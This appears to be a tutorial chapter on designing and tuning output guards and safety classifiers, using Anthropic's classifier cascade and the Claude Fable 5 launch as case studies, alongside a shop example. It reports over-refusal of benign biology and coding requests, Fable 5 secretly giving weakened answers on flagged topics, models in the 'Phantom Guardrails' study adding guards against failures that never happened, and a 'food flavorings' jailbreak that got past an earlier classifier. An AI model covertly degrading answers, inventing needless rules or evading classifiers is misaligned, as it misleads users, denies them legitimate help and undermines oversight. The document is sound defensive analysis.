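When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead in Anthropic's own apps. Developers whose software calls the model directly get a refusal unless they switch this fallback on. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports how Fable 5 scored when the testing company Vals AI ran it on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It got 93.2% with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions and 55.6% when Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure. Opus 4.8 therefore correctly answered about 38% of all the questions after the classifiers had flagged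 them.

This kind of fallback suits Anthropic because the harm the company fears requires an unusually capable model. Disparaging a competitor takes no special ability, so a weaker model might do it just as readily. The shop's fallback should be unable to break the rule, such as a prepared reply that links to the comparison sheet and offers to connect the customer to a member of staff.

### A cheap check on everything and a costly one on the rest

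*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, describes a cascade, a chain of checks in which only suspicious cases reach the expensive one. It protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

1. A linear probe scores every exchange while Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer.
2. If the score is above a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5.
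3. The system combines the two raw scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and refuses if the result is too high.

The classifier judges each answer together with the question. An earlier version read answers on their own, and attackers got past it by having the model call chemicals "food flavorings". The shop's guard also needs the customer's message, because whether a reply like "You're not wrong" is harmless depends on what the customer said.

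The team ran the system in log-only mode on a month of real traffic, starting December 1, 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of all exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, which it would have refused in live use. The probe would have worked poorly for scientists on its own, because it flagged more benign scientific requests than the fine-tuned classifiers did. In the cascade, most of these extra flags led only to some extra computation.

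The average compute per exchange is the compute for the first check plus the escalated share times the compute for the second. In an earlier version of the cascade, the first check was a classifier that used a third as much compute as the second, and about 10% of exchanges were escalated, so the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the second check's compute. With a probe as the first check, which uses almost no compute, the average falls to about 0.055, an eighth as much, which matches the saving the paper reports. The final system used about one-fortieth of the compute of a single classifier that read everything, partly because newer classifiers needed less compute. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of these classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, and this one adds roughly 1%.

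The shop could build a similar cascade from a small classifier on embeddings and a prompted guard. If the classifier escalated 5.5% of 100,000 daily replies, the prompted guard would need about 12 hours of processing a day instead of 225. The classifier's threshold should be low enough that nearly all known violations reach the prompted guard. The guard's own threshold determines how many customers lose their answer, so the shop should set it using compliant cases.

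A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, the scores of the probe and the separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks. If both of the shop's checks mistake recall notices for insults, the cascade will still block the notices.

### Why a refusal rate is not a false-positive rate

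*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares its 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported for the first version. Both are shares of traffic that a system refused, and some of those refusals may have been correct. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the refusal rate is

*R* = *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*).

Suppose the shop's guard has 95% recall and an FPR of 0.05%, and 1 reply in 1,000 is violating. It flags 0.145% of replies, and about two-thirds of those flags are correct. If a guard flagged 0.1% of the same traffic, its flags could all be correct or all be wrong. The flag rate does limit the FPR, which can't exceed *R*/(1 − *b*), where *R* is the flag rate and *b* is the share of replies that are violating. So if nearly all of Sonnet 4.5's traffic is harmless, the system's FPR on that traffic is at most slightly above 0.05%. That figure is an average, so it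 doesn't show how often chemistry students were affected.

The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% also mixes two measures. Anthropic describes the 0.38% as an increase in refusals on harmless queries, which leaves out requests that the model would have refused anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that its own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and that two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%. If these figures are comparable, the final system refuses about a third less than the older design and somewhat more than the intermediate ones.

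The evidence about misses is weaker than the evidence about cost. Testers found one serious attack on the final system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older design. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none.

### Claude Fable 5, from launch to the August rewrite

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Anthropic reported that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and said they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It designed the classifiers to cover most requests in biology and chemistry, so many of the complaints that followed were about Anthropic's choice of a broad rule rather than a classifier's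 mistakes in applying a narrow one.

The average of under 5% gave users in those fields little idea of what to expect. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of its tasks. It also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long pieces of work. Vals AI saw refusals on nearly every biology and cybersecurity question.

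The press and users reported individual cases. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that basic questions about cancer triggered the fallback, and quotes Anthropic as saying it had needed to be "overly conservative" to deploy the model safely. In *Anthropic Released Fable 5*, the user exploringchatgpt (2026) describes asking for a summary of Anthropic's own announcement and getting the weaker model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

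Goldman mainly discusses a sixth response to a flag, which Anthropic soon dropped. When Fable 5 detected requests about building frontier AI models, it gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. But anyone wrongly flagged would get a weakened answer without knowing it, and so would have no reason to complain. Anthropic apologised and said it would make these safeguards visible.

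On June 12, the US government put export controls on the model after Amazon researchers found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. When access returned on July 1, a new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the new classifier also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. The post describes a deliberate "safety margin", in which the classifiers also block requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. This follows the cost rule for thresholds, because Anthropic considers a miss potentially catastrophic, while a false positive usually means that Opus 4.8 answers instead. A disparaging reply costs the shop $36, which would not justify nearly as wide a margin.

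In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The team rewrote the classifier's constitution and described the benign uses in detail.
2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
3. The team produced new training data from the revised list and retrained the classifier.
4. It then checked the new classifier on harmful and dual-use content, meaning content with both beneficial and dangerous uses.

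In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and lab results should now mostly get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. The post gives no miss rate, only a statement that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content.

The 85% drop in fallbacks therefore isn't enough to tell how much better the classifier became at separating safe requests from dangerous ones. Suppose 1,000 fallbacks had included 50 dangerous requests. The 150 that remain could include all 50, or the classifier could now be missing 20 of them. Raising the threshold alone would also have reduced fallbacks, but the classifier would have missed more dangerous requests. Anthropic writes that the classifier has become better at discerning subtle differences, which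 is plausible after new training data, but it published no figures that readers could use to check this.

An operator can copy the order of these steps but probably not their scale. Before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the cybersecurity safeguards, and external testers had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break them. It also keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives. Even so, the narrower biology rule came almost two months after launch. The shop has only two managers and a few hundred labels, but it needs to correct just one short rule, which it can reword in an afternoon.

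### Mistakes that nobody reports

The shop often can't find out whether a block was right, because it never sees whether the customer would have complained, bought the lid or returned it after getting the reply. This matters little for the competitor rule, because a manager can compare the blocked text with the clauses. It matters more for a guard that stops refunds that look dishonest, since the shop may never learn whether the customer was telling the truth.

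One remedy is to let a few flagged cases through at random and follow them up, which is sensible only when a miss would do little harm. If the guard flags 40 refunds a week, each under $30, the shop could approve two of them, risking at most $60 a week. After six months it would have about 50 cases with a known outcome.

The shop will also learn little about misses if the managers label only flagged replies. In the example at the start of this section, 5 of the 98,906 replies that the guard let through violate the policy. A random sample of 1,000 of those 98,906 has about a 5% chance of including even one violation. Reading the replies that scored just below the threshold should turn up more, but it won't reveal violations that scored far below it, so the managers need to read some randomly chosen replies too.

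Appeals help with false positives if customers know that a guard stopped the reply, so the fixed message should tell them and offer a way to reach a person. If one customer in ten appealed, the 50 wrongly blocked answers a day about lids and chargers in the earlier example would lead to about five appeals a day, enough for a manager to notice the pattern within a week. The share of appeals that managers uphold isn't an FPR, because wrongly blocked customers are more likely to appeal. Appeals are also unlikely to reveal false negatives, because a customer who calls Brand X junk and hears "You're not wrong" has no reason to appeal.

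### Turning reports into rules

Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, describe a way to correct a guard from such reports without retraining it. The team, from Google and Seoul National University, leaves the guard model unchanged and adds a memory of written rules to its prompt:

1. During the day, the guard judges cases, and users report its mistakes along with the verdict they think is right.
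2. At the end of the day, a larger model reads the new reports and writes up to three broad rules, each with a recommended verdict. Software merges rules that are nearly the same as older ones.
3. Software also groups similar reported cases. If a group contains both allowed and refused cases, it writes narrower local rules based on how the two differ.
4. For each new case, the system retrieves up to two broad rules and two local ones that resemble it and adds them to the guard's prompt. If it finds none that it can use, the guard judges as before.

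If customers report blocked recall notices, for example, the system might write the rule "Passing on news of a competitor's recall is allowed". This is too broad, because clause 4 requires a notice on file. Once someone reports an invented recall, the group contains both allowed and prohibited messages, and a local rule can distinguish them.

A confidence gate also limits over-generalisation. For each broad rule, the system counts the reports that support it, *s*, and those that contradict it, *c*. From these counts and a uniform prior, it calculates a lower bound that the rule's true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. The rule reaches the guard only if this bound is at least 0.55. With no contradictions, the bound is 0.05^(1/(*s* + 1)), which gives 0.22 after one supporting report, just under 0.55 after four and 0.61 after five. A rule therefore needs about five supporting reports, or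 about seven if one report contradicts it. Local rules skip the gate because they are meant to mark exceptions.

Kim and colleagues simulated 5 to 10 days of use on three benchmarks about privacy and harmful agent behaviour, with 50 or 60 cases a day. They tested the result on separate cases and deliberately reversed some of the reported verdicts. The table gives the average F1 for a guard running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model.

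| | All reports correct | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard without memory | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Broad rules only (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

When all the reports were correct, the local rules accounted for most of LiSA's advantage. F1 was 0.931 without the local rules and 0.959 without the gate. With 20% of the reports reversed, removing the gate lowered F1 from 0.917 to 0.854.

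In the simulation, the system learned of every mistake the guard made on the day's cases, including every miss. In a real shop, reports would come mostly from customers who didn't get an answer, so the memory would fill with rules that allow requests and the guard would gradually become more permissive. LiSA can require more evidence for rules that allow than for rules that refuse, but Kim and colleagues say they haven't shown that this controls the balance. They also report only accuracy and F1, so the effect on over-blocking isn't known.

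The gate is also weaker than it looks, because all of a day's reports count towards each rule written that day, whatever their subject. Seven wrongly blocked replies on seven different subjects could be enough to activate a broad rule about one of them. A manager could catch this by reading each new rule before it takes effect, which is little work with at most three new rules a day.

The method only works with a guard that reads instructions. For a small trained classifier, the confirmed reports become new labels, and the managers should pair each wrongly blocked reply with a closely matched one that does violate the policy, as in the original labelled set.

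### Guards against failures that never happened

An operator might also have a model read the logs and propose new guards. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, tested whether a model would do this when there was nothing to fix. They built a simple board game and showed a model records of games in which every move was labelled "legal". The model could add guards from a menu of four, including one that blocked "special-rule violations", which never occurred in these games.

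Five models each ran 12 times per condition. When the records had no noticeable pattern, the models added the special-rule guard in 0 of 60 runs. When some games happened to include a repeated square, they added it in 15 of 60, citing violations of a rule the game didn't have. When the records included a real illegal move, they added it in all 60. GLM-5.1 produced 11 of the 15 false cases and two models produced none, so the rate depends heavily on the model.

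The models did this only when the pattern resembled a familiar rule from other board games, nobody had told them the list of rules was complete, and their instructions assumed that the games contained failures. Changing any one of these conditions brought the count to zero. For the shop, the equivalent might be an agent giving several customers the same discount code. A model asked to "fix the failures in these chats" could add a guard against discount abuse, even though the shop meant everyone to have the code.

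The invented guard did no harm in the game because it had nothing to block, but the shop's guard would block discounts for customers entitled to them.

Wang and colleagues then let the models add guards over four rounds, but not remove them. The system accepted any change that didn't worsen the score, which counted only games without failures. After four rounds, 11 of 60 runs had the special-rule guard, even though the instructions no longer assumed failures. When a model had to cite a game containing a confirmed failure that the new guard would prevent, none of the 60 runs added the special-rule guard. With the same requirement, all 60 runs on records with real failures still added the guards they needed.

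The shop can apply the same condition to people as well as models. Every new rule should come with at least one real reply that a manager has confirmed as violating. Keeping that reply on file gives the shop a reason to delete the rule if the policy changes and the reply becomes compliant. LiSA similarly keeps its set of rules from growing endlessly by rebuilding it from all past reports at each update.

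### When the policy or the traffic changes

If the shop starts selling Brand X jars in November, "Brand X jars break" no longer violates the competitor rule, because clause 2 says that a supplier is not a competitor. The managers may still want a different rule against it. The shop can update a prompted guard by changing its list of suppliers, but the managers have to relabel every example that mentions Brand X before the shop can retrain a classifier. They can find those examples quickly if each label records the clause and policy version behind it. With either kind of guard, the shop then has to reset the threshold and rerun its hard-negative tests.

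The traffic can also change while the policy stays the same, for example when the shop moves its agent to a newer model that words replies differently. The shop can easily watch for such changes by tracking the daily number of flags. If the guard normally flags 1,094 replies a day, random variation alone would rarely move the count by more than about 100. But a rise doesn't show whether the guard is wrong. If Brand X recalls a jar, the number could rise because the guard is flagging hundreds of legitimate recall notices or because the agent has started to disparage the jar. Someone has to read a sample of the flags to find out. The shop should also count flags by clause, because a rise under one clause can cancel out a fall under another in the total.

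A threshold set on someone else's text can also make a guard refuse less than intended on customers' traffic, the opposite of what Bista and colleagues found with emails. *Constitutional Classifiers++* set its older and intermediate designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and all of them refused less than that on Anthropic's own traffic.

### Starting in log-only mode

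An operator can measure these changes without affecting customers by running a new guard in log-only mode, as Anthropic did for a month. A shop with 500 replies a day needs about six days to collect the 2,995 compliant replies that could support an FPR below 0.1%, and longer to cover weekends and rare subjects. It would also learn whether the wrong blocks would do more harm than the disparaging replies.

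If the shop has no other guard, every violation gets through in the meantime. An operator that can't accept this, for example when refunds are large, can send flagged cases to a person from the first day and log the rest.

When the shop replaces a guard, the old one can keep blocking while the new one only logs. The new guard has to score each reply before the old one replaces it with the fixed message. Otherwise the log will lack scores for the replies the old guard blocks, which matter most. The managers then need to read only the replies on which the two guards disagree, because the others don't help show which guard is better.

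Suppose the old guard flags 700 replies in one week and the new one flags 650, with 500 in common. Someone then reads the 350 replies that only one guard flagged. Of the 200 that only the old guard flagged, 180 are compliant, and of the 150 that only the new guard flagged, 60 are. The new guard therefore makes 120 fewer false positives and catches 70 more violations. The comparison doesn't cover violations that both guards let through.
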